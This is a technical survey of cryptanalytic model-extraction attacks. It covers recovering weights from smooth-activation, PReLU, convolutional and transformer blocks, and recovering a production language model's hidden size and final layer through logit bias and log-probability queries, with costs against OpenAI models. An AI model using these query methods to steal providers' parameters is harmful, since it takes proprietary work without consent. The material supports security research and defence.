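Fefferman's theorem covers tanh networks of any depth. The output function determines the number of layers, their widths, and all the weights and biases, up to two kinds of change that leave the function the same: reordering the units in a layer, and reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. The sign reversal has no effect because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

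The theorem assumes that no weight or bias is zero, that no two units in a layer have biases with the same absolute value, and that the ratios between weights leaving the same unit avoid certain simple fractions. Random weights meet these conditions with probability one.

The proof extends the function to complex inputs, where tanh(z) has poles, points near which it grows without limit. They lie at z = iπ/2 plus any integer multiple of iπ. For a unit that computes tanh(2t − 1), the poles form a vertical column at Re(t) = 0.5, spaced π/2 apart. In general, the poles of tanh(wt + b) are spaced π/|w| apart in a column at Re(t) = −b/w. Here the spacing gives |w| = 2, and the column's position gives b = −1 if w is positive.

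Poles also show which layer a unit belongs to. Near a pole of a first-layer unit, the input to a second-layer unit takes arbitrarily large values and passes through infinitely many of the second unit's poles. The second-layer poles therefore accumulate around each first-layer pole, and in deeper networks these clusters themselves accumulate.

An attacker can query only finitely many real inputs and gets rounded answers. Tiny errors on the real line can become huge at the poles. For example, adding 10⁻⁹·cos(40t) to the function changes the answer at any real input by at most a billionth, but at the height of the nearest pole in the example, the added term has magnitude about 22,000. So although the complete function determines the weights, the proof doesn't provide a finite list of queries or a practical way to compute the weights.

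### Curvature instead of corners

What an attacker can measure in a smooth network is curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With one input this takes three queries:

f''(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h))/h².

A function of several inputs has a second derivative for each pair of inputs, and these form a matrix called the Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer, the entry for inputs i and k is the sum over all hidden units j of u_j·φ''(z_j)·w_ji·w_jk, where z_j is the input to unit j and φ'' is the second derivative of the activation function.

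Take the two-unit network from the single-layer attack and replace ReLU with SiLU:

f(x) = 3·SiLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·SiLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

At (7, −13) the first unit's input is 0, where SiLU has a second derivative of 0.5. The second unit's input is 20, where the second derivative is only about −4 × 10⁻⁸. To six decimal places, the Hessian therefore contains only the first unit's contribution:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
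|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1.5 |

Both rows are multiples of (1, 0.5), the signature that the ReLU attack found from a jump in the gradient. The attacker can also compare gradients as before, but at points further apart. At z = −20 and z = 20, the slope of SiLU differs from 0 and 1, respectively, by about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the difference between the gradients is almost exactly the unit's contribution.

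In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (CRYPTO 2026), Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues present an attack that recovers the weights and biases of deep networks whose activation is nearly linear outside a narrow zone, such as GELU, SiLU, SELU or sigmoid. The attack combines higher derivatives with a comparison of neighbouring near-linear zones. For several activations, they found signatures easier to recover than with ReLU.

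They also showed that keeping the activation function secret gives little protection, because an attacker can identify it. For example, the curvature along a line through a single unit's bend has a peak with a dip on each side, and the ratio of each dip's depth to the peak's height depends on the activation function but not on the unit's weights. This ratio is about 14% for GELU and about 7% for SiLU.

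Curvature does not reveal a unit's sign. SiLU and GELU both satisfy φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the identity that Daniely and Granot used for ReLU, so reversing that sign changes the function only by a linear term, which has no curvature. Asselineau and colleagues call such activations affine-symmetric and analyse the resulting ambiguity in deep networks, according to Shi and Fu's *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

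Isolating one unit becomes harder as the network grows, because all the others have to be in a near-linear zone at the same time. If each of 127 other units independently has a one-in-ten chance of being in its curved zone, all of them avoid it at only about one input in 650,000. In the first layer, an attacker can improve the odds by sending larger inputs, if the service accepts them. If inputs a hundred times larger cut each unit's chance to one in a thousand, all 127 avoid their curved zones 88% of the time.

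Sigmoid and tanh also make deeper layers harder to extract because they are nearly flat for large positive and large negative inputs. If every first-layer unit is in a flat region, small changes in the input hardly affect the second layer.

Measuring curvature also takes more precision than measuring slopes, because the attacker divides by the step twice. For an output near 1 and a step of 0.001, rounding can change the measured second derivative by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.24 in 32-bit.

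### PReLU and other activations with corners

Several common activations lie between ReLU and the smooth functions:

| Activation | Slope far below zero | Slope far above zero | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | slope jumps at 0 |
| PReLU | s | 1 | slope jumps at 0 |
| HardTanh | 0 | 0 | slope jumps at −1 and 1 |
| Step | 0 | 0 | value jumps at 0 |
| ELU | 0 | 1 | curvature jumps at 0 |
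| SiLU, GELU | 0 | 1 | smooth |
| Sigmoid, tanh | 0 | 0 | smooth |

PReLU is a version of Leaky ReLU in which training sets the slope s for negative inputs separately for each unit. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the critical-point method still finds the signatures. The gradient jumps by a multiple of the unit's weights, as with ReLU, but the jump is 1 − s times as large.

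The extraction fails at sign recovery. One test looks for a side on which the unit has no effect, and it no longer works because a PReLU unit affects the output on both sides. The statistical vote becomes less reliable, especially when the slope s is close to 1. On a network with two hidden layers of 210 units, trained to tell the digits 9 and 2 apart with slopes above 0.9, the vote got 29 signs wrong in the first layer and 48 in the second. Collecting many more critical points corrected none of them.

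Chen and colleagues instead measure how strongly the unit affects the output on each side of its boundary. If the effect is 6 on one side and 1.5 on the other, the stronger side is the positive one, and s = 1.5/6 = 0.25. This relies on their assumption that s is between 0 and 1. Without it, the signs would be ambiguous, because a unit with slope s computes the same function as a reversed unit with slope 1/s and suitably adjusted outgoing weights.

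Errors in the slopes carry over to deeper layers, so a second version of the method recovers each slope as a weight. Because PReLU(z) = ReLU(z) − s·ReLU(−z), a PReLU unit can be split into two ReLU units. This makes s part of the next layer's weights, and the attacker can refine it along with them. This version recovered every sign in the networks where the vote had failed.

Because PReLU units don't output zero for negative inputs, every unit in the previous layer adds an unknown to the equations for the current one. With ReLU, about half of those unknowns drop out at any one critical point. The PReLU attack therefore fails if the previous layer is wider than any layer before it, including the input. The original ReLU attack still works with some widening, but Chen and colleagues found that it failed on a 10-30-30-1 network.

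*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives separate methods for Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function, using either raw scores or labels alone. HardTanh, which cuts its input off at −1 and 1, makes it possible to recover the size of a unit's weights, which ReLU leaves undetermined. A HardTanh unit with input weight w has two bends, 2/|w| apart. For example, HardTanh(2x − 4) bends at x = 1.5 and x = 2.5, a distance of 1, so |w| = 2. The paper also discusses whether mixing several activations in one network would make extraction harder.

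### Convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, still consist of linear steps and ReLU units. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes one value at each position. For a row of four pixels and the kernel (a, b), the values are ax₁ + bx₂, ax₂ + bx₃ and ax₃ + bx₄. This is an ordinary layer with the weight matrix

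| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | a | b | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | a | b |

Each row is a shifted copy of the same kernel, so the signature of one unit gives the signatures of all three. For real images, this leaves far fewer weights to recover. A 5 × 5 kernel applied to a 32 × 32 image without padding produces 784 values from 25 weights, while a fully connected layer of the same size would have 802,816 weights.

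Graph networks, which process items joined by links, have a similar structure if the links are fixed. In a simple version, each item's unit multiplies that item's input by a and its neighbours' inputs by b. If items 1, 2 and 3 form a chain, the unit for item 1 has the weights (a, b, 0). An attacker who can choose every item's input and see the raw scores could recover the ratio of a to b, and the zero would show that items 1 and 3 have no direct link.

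Max pooling, a common step after convolution, keeps only the largest value in each small window. The network remains piecewise-linear, since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p), but it gains a new kind of boundary where two values in a window tie. There, the gradient jumps by a multiple of the difference between two rows of the matrix. For the first two rows above, this difference is (a, b − a, −b, 0). If the attacker measures (2, 1, −3, 0), the kernel is (2, 3) up to a common factor, and the middle entry matches, since 3 − 2 = 1. The attacker cannot learn the bias from ties, because it is the same in both values and cancels.

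Max pooling also hides some of the ordinary critical points. A ReLU switching at zero affects the output only if every other value in its window is negative or zero. Chen, Tang and colleagues presented an attack at CRYPTO 2026 that uses both kinds of boundary.

### Reading the architecture from the weights

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues showed how to recover a convolutional network's architecture as well, using the positions of the nonzero entries in the recovered vectors.

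- **Layer type.** A unit in a fully connected layer usually depends on every input, while a convolutional unit depends on a small patch.
- **Kernel size and stride.** At an ordinary critical point, the nonzero entries form a square the size of the kernel. The smallest distance between the positions of different squares gives the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step.
- **Padding.** Some networks surround the image with zeros so that the kernel can extend past the edge. Squares at the edge then appear cut off.
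- **Channels.** A layer can apply several kernels, each producing its own output channel. The attacker groups proportional vectors and counts the groups.
- **Pooling.** Ties reveal max pooling, and the largest distance between two tied patches gives the window size. Average pooling instead leaves blocks of equal entries in the vectors recovered from the next layer.

Their attack recovered the complete architecture of every network they tested. In one test, 700 critical points per layer were enough to recover the architecture of a network whose three convolutional layers had different kernel sizes, strides, padding and pooling. For a network with two convolutional layers, recovering the architecture and parameters together took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. Recovering the architecture used about 214,000 of these queries, all of which the parameter recovery needed anyway.

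The method works with raw scores or labels, because both lead to the same vectors. It still assumes 64-bit arithmetic, unrestricted inputs, ReLU throughout, and convolutional layers that all come before the fully connected ones. The tested networks are small by current standards, and one is a variant of LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s.

### What a transformer changes

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, break the assumptions in several places. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Normalisation steps keep the numbers at a steady scale.

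Attention multiplies inputs by one another, so its output is not linear in any region. When each token is a single number, the model scores the relevance of token x₂ to token x₁ as (q·x₁)(k·x₂), where q and k are weights, and converts such scores into proportions with softmax. The output depends on q and k only through their product, so doubling q and halving k changes nothing. When each token is a list of numbers, q and k become matrices. In the basic design, if an attention unit has 64 dimensions, any invertible 64 × 64 matrix can be inserted between them and cancelled by its inverse, which leaves 4,096 numbers undetermined.

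Normalisation commonly subtracts a list's average from each entry and divides by the list's standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so this step is not piecewise-linear either. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, show that normalisation adds curvature to the Hessian, which an attacker would have to separate from that of the feed-forward network. The residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, is linear and so adds no curvature.

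Many feed-forward networks in language models also use gated units, which multiply two linear functions of the input after applying an activation to one of them:

SiLU(g·x)·(v·x).

Even with ReLU in place of SiLU, this would be quadratic on the active side, so its slope would never be constant there.

Measuring slopes and curvature requires changing an input by a small amount, such as 0.001. Users of a language model also can't do this, because they send tokens and can only replace one with another. Image models don't have this obstacle, since pixel values can change gradually.

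### Attacks on isolated blocks

Researchers have recovered parts of transformers by assuming they can query a single feed-forward network directly, with any numerical input, and see its full output. Hasan and Vassilev tested this on small image transformers whose feed-forward networks have 64 inputs and 128 hidden units. They measured the Hessian of each of the 64 outputs at one point. Each query returns all the outputs, so this takes 2·64² + 1 = 8,193 queries in total. Each Hessian is a different weighted sum of contributions from the same 128 hidden units, so they used optimisation to search for one set of weight directions that fits all the Hessians.

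The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, which corresponds to angles of roughly 23 and 20 degrees. This is much less precise than the ReLU attacks. Hasan and Vassilev then kept the directions fixed and fitted the remaining parameters with another 12,000 queries. When the copied network replaced the original, the image classifiers gave the same label as before on 93% of test images for GELU and 95% for SiLU.

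Shi and Fu attacked gated units in published language models. They use Hessians to find candidate directions for g, then query each input x together with its opposite, −x. For a single gated unit,

f(x) + f(−x) = (g·x)(v·x),

f(x) − f(−x) = (g·x)(v·x)·tanh(g·x/2).

The difference stays the same if the sign of g is reversed, so the attacker can use it to find the other weights and the size of g before knowing its sign. The sum changes sign with g, so the attacker can then use it to find the sign. For example, if g·x = 2 and v·x = 3, the two outputs are 5.28 and 0.72, which add up to 6. If g were reversed, they would add up to −6.

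The attacker finds the size of g by comparing small inputs with large ones. The factor tanh(g·x/2) is nearly proportional to g·x for small inputs but levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, and the input size at which it levels off depends on the size of g.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the attack reproduced 128 of the 1,024 outputs of the feed-forward network in each of six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with median relative errors between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. It took up to about 28 million queries per layer. On one layer of Gemma-3-1B, it covered all the inputs and outputs with a median error of 0.5%.

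The attack was much weaker at the lower precision language models normally use. On one Qwen layer in 16-bit arithmetic, with 192 of the inputs and 512 of the outputs, the median error was 4.6% and only about 2% of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. Most of the directions were accurate, but the worst match had a cosine similarity of 0.05, so the attack had effectively missed at least one unit.

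An attacker using an ordinary language-model service can neither choose a block's inputs nor see its outputs, because attention, normalisation and other blocks lie between that block and the model's own inputs and outputs. In August 2026 Shi and Fu described working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs as an unsolved problem, and no full extraction of a transformer from its final outputs has been published. Through a commercial service, attackers have recovered only the final linear layer, up to a change of basis.

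## The final linear layer of a language model

The last step of a language model is linear, however complicated the earlier ones are. Attention, normalisation and gated units turn a prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The model then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the raw scores for the next token. LLaMA 65B, an open model from 2023, has a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its W has 262 million entries, about 0.4% of the model's parameters.

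With an ordinary linear model, the attacker knows the inputs and solves for the weights, but here the attacker knows neither factor of the product W·h. There are far more scores than entries in h, so the scores can't vary independently, and the relations between them reveal much of W. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), both published in March 2024, describe attacks on commercial models that use these relations. These attacks start at the last layer, unlike those on ReLU networks, which start at the first.

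### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose a model has four words and a hidden vector of length two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are then h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, so every answer obeys two fixed relations, s₃ = s₁ + s₂ and s₄ = s₁ − s₂. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
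| C | (−1, 2) | −1, 2, 1, −3 |

The scores for C are those for B minus those for A. The three answers therefore have rank 2, the length of h, and further prompts would not raise the rank.

For real models, attackers find the rank by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the size of each, called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The table above has singular values 6.7, 3.9 and 0, so its rank is 2. Rounding makes the zeros slightly positive, so attackers count the values before the sharpest drop. When Carlini and colleagues queried Pythia 1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with the number of prompts until it reached about 2,048, then stopped rising.

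The answers also contain a distorted copy of W. The scores for A and B, written as columns, form a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This matrix is W·G, where the columns of G are the secret hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). With more prompts than necessary, singular value decomposition produces a similarly distorted copy that is less sensitive to rounding.

### What the scores leave open

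The attacker can't determine G, because W·h = (WG)·(G⁻¹h) for every invertible matrix G. In the example, the true W with hidden vector (−1, 2) and the copy with (−1, 1) both give the scores for C. This ambiguity is the matrix version of rescaling a ReLU unit. For d = 4,096, it leaves all 16.8 million entries of G undetermined.

Part of this ambiguity would remain whatever method the attacker used. Most language models normalise the hidden vector just before the final step, which gives it the same length for every prompt (counting any learned rescaling as part of W). Rotations preserve length, and Carlini and colleagues proved that in the usual transformer designs one can rotate the hidden vectors and adjust the other weights without changing any output. The attacker therefore needs outside knowledge to choose the right rotation. Knowing that the provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8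 bits, for example, would rule out almost every rotated version of W, but finding the one that fits is NP-hard in general.

The attacker can use the copy of W to compute the hidden vector for any prompt, up to the same unknown G. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses such vectors to reconstruct hidden prompts. The vectors reveal almost nothing about the weights of the earlier layers, since any layers that produce the same vectors fit the scores equally well. The rank method can't be repeated one layer down either, because a single nonlinear step breaks it, as the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains.

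Some of the earlier weights may not affect the scores at all. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with one nonlinear block below the final layer. In the toy model, 1,792 of the block's 2,048 first-layer weights could change without changing any output, because the block's inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions. Khilar takes this as the reason the attack stops at one layer, but the toy model was designed to use only those 8 directions, and a production model may use many more.

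### Rebuilding the scores from a few log-probabilities

Commercial services did not return all the raw scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. Users could combine these two features to recover every score up to a shared additive constant.

If the service returns only the top two log-probabilities for prompt A, whose scores are 2, 1, 3 and 1, word 2 is left out. Adding a bias of 10 to word 2 raises its score to 11, and the service now returns −0.0005 for word 2 and −8.0005 for word 3. In a softmax model, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the scores, so word 2's biased score is 8 higher than word 3's. Subtracting the bias of 10 shows that word 2's original score is 2 lower than word 3's.

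The shared constant is still unknown, so the attacker subtracts each answer's average score from its scores before computing the rank. In the toy model, the relation s₃ + s₄ = 2s₁ holds even when the same constant is added to every score.

If each query returns five log-probabilities, one serves as the reference and the other four give new scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding d alone takes far fewer queries, because slightly more than d tokens and d prompts are enough. Once the attacker has d independent score vectors, d scores from any new vector determine the rest, just as s₁ and s₂ determine s₃ and s₄. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for d = 4,096 this reduces the number of queries per prompt from 20,000 to 800. Both figures assume a faster but less stable way of reading the scores.

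The attack also works when the service returns less information. If it returns only the top log-probability, lowering another token's score by 1 raises that log-probability slightly, and the size of the rise gives the other token's probability. If it returns no log-probabilities, the attacker can use binary search to find the bias at which a token becomes the top choice, much as with a label-only linear classifier. Carlini and colleagues' best method for this last case took 3.7 queries per score and gave 18 bits of precision, compared with 0.25 queries and 23 bits when the service returned five log-probabilities.

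### The attacks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that they had found the correct hidden size each time:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
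| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recovered the final layer's weight matrix W only for ada and babbage. The copies were close but not exact. With the best linear map G, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix in the paper's tests on open models.

Those tests covered six open models, including LLaMA 65B, and the attack found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at its default precision.

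Finlayson and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 score vectors and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true embedding size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted answers would explain the excess. OpenAI has not published the figure, and Carlini and colleagues withheld it at OpenAI's request.

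The set of possible score vectors is also a signature of the model. If a provider's scores change but still obey the same linear relations, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the relations change, W has changed. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates or to identify a company that resells an open model as its own.

### What providers changed

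Carlini and colleagues notified the affected services in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the blog post, both companies restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that the bias still influenced which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

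Access to log-probabilities has since narrowed as well. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists how many each model returns per token:

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | up to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | up to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | none |
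| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | up to 5, in some configurations |
| Claude, all models | – | none |

Other services remain more open. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the endpoints it could reach, 23%, including those for all the available xAI models, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities.

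According to OpenAI's help page, some models still accepted a logit bias in 2026, with values from −100 to 100. Where the bias still affects the output, the bisection attack remains possible in principle, since it needs no log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about ten times as much when logit bias and log-probabilities can't be used together.

### Estimating the size without a bias

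*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stricter interface, which offers no logit bias and returns only the log-probability of the token the model produces. The attack, NightVision, sends each prompt up to a million times to collect log-probabilities for many different tokens. The prompts are strings of unusual characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which make the model's choice of token more varied. The attacker keeps a set of tokens that all appeared for every prompt in a large group, so their log-probabilities form a table with no gaps. The singular values of this table give an estimate of d.

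On 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and another eight were within 10%, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. The table needs more than d tokens to show the full rank, and even the largest number of samples was probably too small for some models.

The attack is also expensive. Where its estimate came within 30% of the true hidden size, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The median budget was about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. The attack only approximates the hidden size and does not recover any weights.

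### Narrowing the ambiguity

Normalised hidden vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid. The rank method doesn't use this property. In the toy model, if the length is 1, the scores would satisfy s₁² + s₂² = 1 as well as the two linear relations. An attacker can fit an ellipsoid to the scores to work out how G stretches the hidden vectors, which leaves only a rotation unknown. For d = 4,096, this reduces the number of unknowns from 16.8 million to 8.4 million.

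The equation of the ellipsoid is linear in its coefficients, but there are d(d + 3)/2 of them, so the attacker needs far more score vectors. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that recovering the ellipsoid of babbage-002 would take 1.2 million score vectors and cost about $1,000, and that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost over $150,000. These prices assume an interface that lets users find any token's log-probability. Computing time grows with the sixth power of d, and the paper extrapolates that the computation would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and d = 64.

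They suggest using this difficulty to settle disputes about whether a provider's model produced a given output. A trusted third party that held the ellipsoid could easily check whether a score vector lies on it, and nobody without the ellipsoid has a practical way to forge such a vector.

Noise harms the recovery of W much more than the estimate of d. Khilar simulated a model with d = 64 and scores of typical size 1. Even when the noise was as large as the scores, the singular values still gave exactly 64, but the error in W grew in proportion to the noise. Commercial services add some noise unintentionally. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x", the log-probabilities varied between queries.

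### Copying behaviour through low rank

A low rank can also help an attacker copy a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the idea from the next token to whole continuations of a prompt. If the table of scores for these continuations is close to low rank, a polynomial-time algorithm that can query the scores produces a model that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the target. Without queries, learning is probably infeasible even for rank 2, because such models can encode noisy parities, which researchers widely believe are too hard to learn from examples alone. The guarantee is theoretical, and its error bound grows with the vocabulary, the length of the text and the table's distance from low rank.

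## Networks that hide their scores: labels, rounding and built-in defences

The layer-by-layer attacks find critical points by detecting changes in the slope of a raw score. An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure these slopes, so until 2024 researchers generally regarded label-only access as a defence against exact extraction. If an image classifier returns "dog" on both sides of a critical point, the attacker sees no change there. The attacker can find where "dog" turns into "car", but this shows only that the two highest scores are equal at that point, which by itself gives no information about any hidden unit.

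### Corners in the decision boundary

Inside one linear region every score is linear, so the points where two scores are equal form a flat piece. When a hidden unit switches, the slopes change and the decision boundary changes direction. Each bend in the boundary is therefore a critical point of some unit. Carlini and colleagues based their 2025 label-only attack on these bends.

Suppose a classifier returns "inside" wherever

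f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

is negative, and "outside" everywhere else. Its decision boundary is a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The first unit switches along the line x₁ = 0, which passes through the opposite corners (0, 1) and (0, −1). The other two units switch along the lines through the other two pairs of opposite corners. An attacker who finds the six corners and pairs them correctly has found where all three units switch, without seeing a single score.

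With two inputs, the attacker can't tell from the corners alone which ones to pair, because any two points lie on a line. This ambiguity disappears when the network has more inputs. The attacker first measures each flat piece's normal, the vector perpendicular to it. For example, raising x₁ by 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5) moves the point outside the hexagon, and bisection shows that lowering x₂ by 0.1 brings it back to the boundary, so the two entries of the normal are equal. Labels reveal each normal only up to a scale factor.

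When a unit switches, the gradient changes by a multiple of the unit's weights, so the weight vector lies in the plane spanned by the normals on the two sides of the bend. A second bend of the same unit gives a second plane, and the weights lie along the line where the two planes meet. For example, take a network with four inputs and these normals:

| Bend | Normal on one side | Normal on the other side |
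|---|---|---|
| first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 1, 0) |
| second | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 4, 0, 1) |

Both planes contain the unit's signature, (1, 2, 0, 0). With four or more inputs, planes from different units almost always meet only at the origin, so a shared line also indicates that the two bends belong to the same unit. The attacker can then compute the bias from either bend. For deeper layers, the attacker uses the recovered layers to convert the bends and normals into hidden values, as in the attacks on raw scores.

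An attacker who sees only labels cannot find a unit that never affects the decision boundary. For example, adding ReLU(x₁ − 2) to f raises the score wherever x₁ is above 2, but f is already positive there, so no label changes. An attacker who sees scores would find this unit.

### Polynomial queries, exponential time

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first label-only attack on ReLU networks in 2024. It needs only polynomially many queries, but it takes exponential time because it tries every combination of signs for a layer. It also works only on two-class classifiers with certain architectures. They demonstrated it on networks with at most four hidden units in up to two layers.

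The 2025 attack by Carlini and colleagues handles any number of classes and finds signs by measurement instead of search. From a bend caused by the target unit, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer causes the next bend. Later units tend to change faster on the side where the target unit is active, so the next bend usually comes sooner on that side. Suppose a later unit's input is 6 away from zero and changes at a rate of 3 when the target unit is on and 2 when it is off. The next bend is then at a distance of 2 on the active side and 3 on the inactive side. The effect can be reversed at some bends, so the attacker takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 of them.

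Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a classifier for small colour photographs that had 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters, but their experiment did not rely on labels alone. According to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the program for recovering signs computed the boundary's normals from the target's own weights and read the hidden units' states to detect when they switched. It also skipped deciding which bends belong together. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a simple version of this step would take weeks for a million bends.

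A later version of their paper adds a complete extraction from labels alone. Ito and colleagues point out that the target network was artificial, with weights that had not been trained on data.

### The dispute over polynomial time

A label-only attack needs at least two bends for each unit. The claim that the attack runs in polynomial time assumes that polynomially many queries are enough to find them, which is reasonable if every unit is on for a fair share of inputs and off for the rest. In October 2025 Ito and colleagues showed that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper.

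They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer to classify handwritten digits and clothing. They then fed the networks random Gaussian inputs and measured how often the least active unit in each layer was on and how often the most active one was off. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. In the tenth layer, the number of bends they found for a unit was roughly proportional to the chance that the unit is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other. This chance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that activate the unit. It is about 2 in a million for a unit that is off for one input in a million, and one half for a unit that is on half the time, which therefore has about 250,000 times as many bends.

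The copy can leave out a unit that is almost always off with little harm. Leaving out a unit that is almost always on makes the equations for the next layer wrong, because the unit feeds a changing value into that layer. Ito and colleagues removed one such unit from the ninth layer and tried to recover the signatures of the tenth. The error fell at first as they collected more bends, then levelled off. In their tests with 16 to 256 units per layer, wider networks had smaller errors, but an attacker cannot choose the target's width.

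Cross-layer extraction recovers a missing unit's effect from bends in the next layer. Suppose the missing unit computes ReLU(2a + b + 100), where a and b are outputs of the layer before. If the unit never switches off, its ReLU has no effect, and a unit in the next layer that gives it a weight of 3 receives 6a + 3b + 300 from it. The attacker can recover this linear term from the next layer's bends. The other units in that layer receive multiples of the same expression, so the attacker can also use these terms to tell how many units are always on. The copy is correct as long as those units stay on.

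These measurements count how often random inputs switch a unit. A search aimed at one unit might find a switch sooner, but no search can succeed if no input switches the unit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can recover the weights of every deep network, even from raw scores, because it would fail on the networks with a secret key. The same limit applies to label-only methods, because an attacker with scores could compute the labels and run any such method. The dispute is therefore about trained networks, where the answer depends on how their units behave. Carlini and colleagues had allowed for networks designed to resist the attack, but expected failures to be unlikely in normally trained ones.

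### The attacks of 2026

In August 2026 Zirui Chen and colleagues published much faster ways to match bends. The 2025 method compares two bends by computing the rank of about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. One of the new methods computes the rank of only the four normals. In the earlier example, that rank is 3, because the two planes share a line. For two bends from different units, it would normally be 4. A second method computes one approximate signature for each bend, then checks whether any two are nearly parallel. It took about a minute for 2,000 bends, while the 2025 method would have taken an estimated 847 hours.

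They tested the attack on a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units, using only its labels:

| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Time | Time with the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 3 minutes | 55 minutes |
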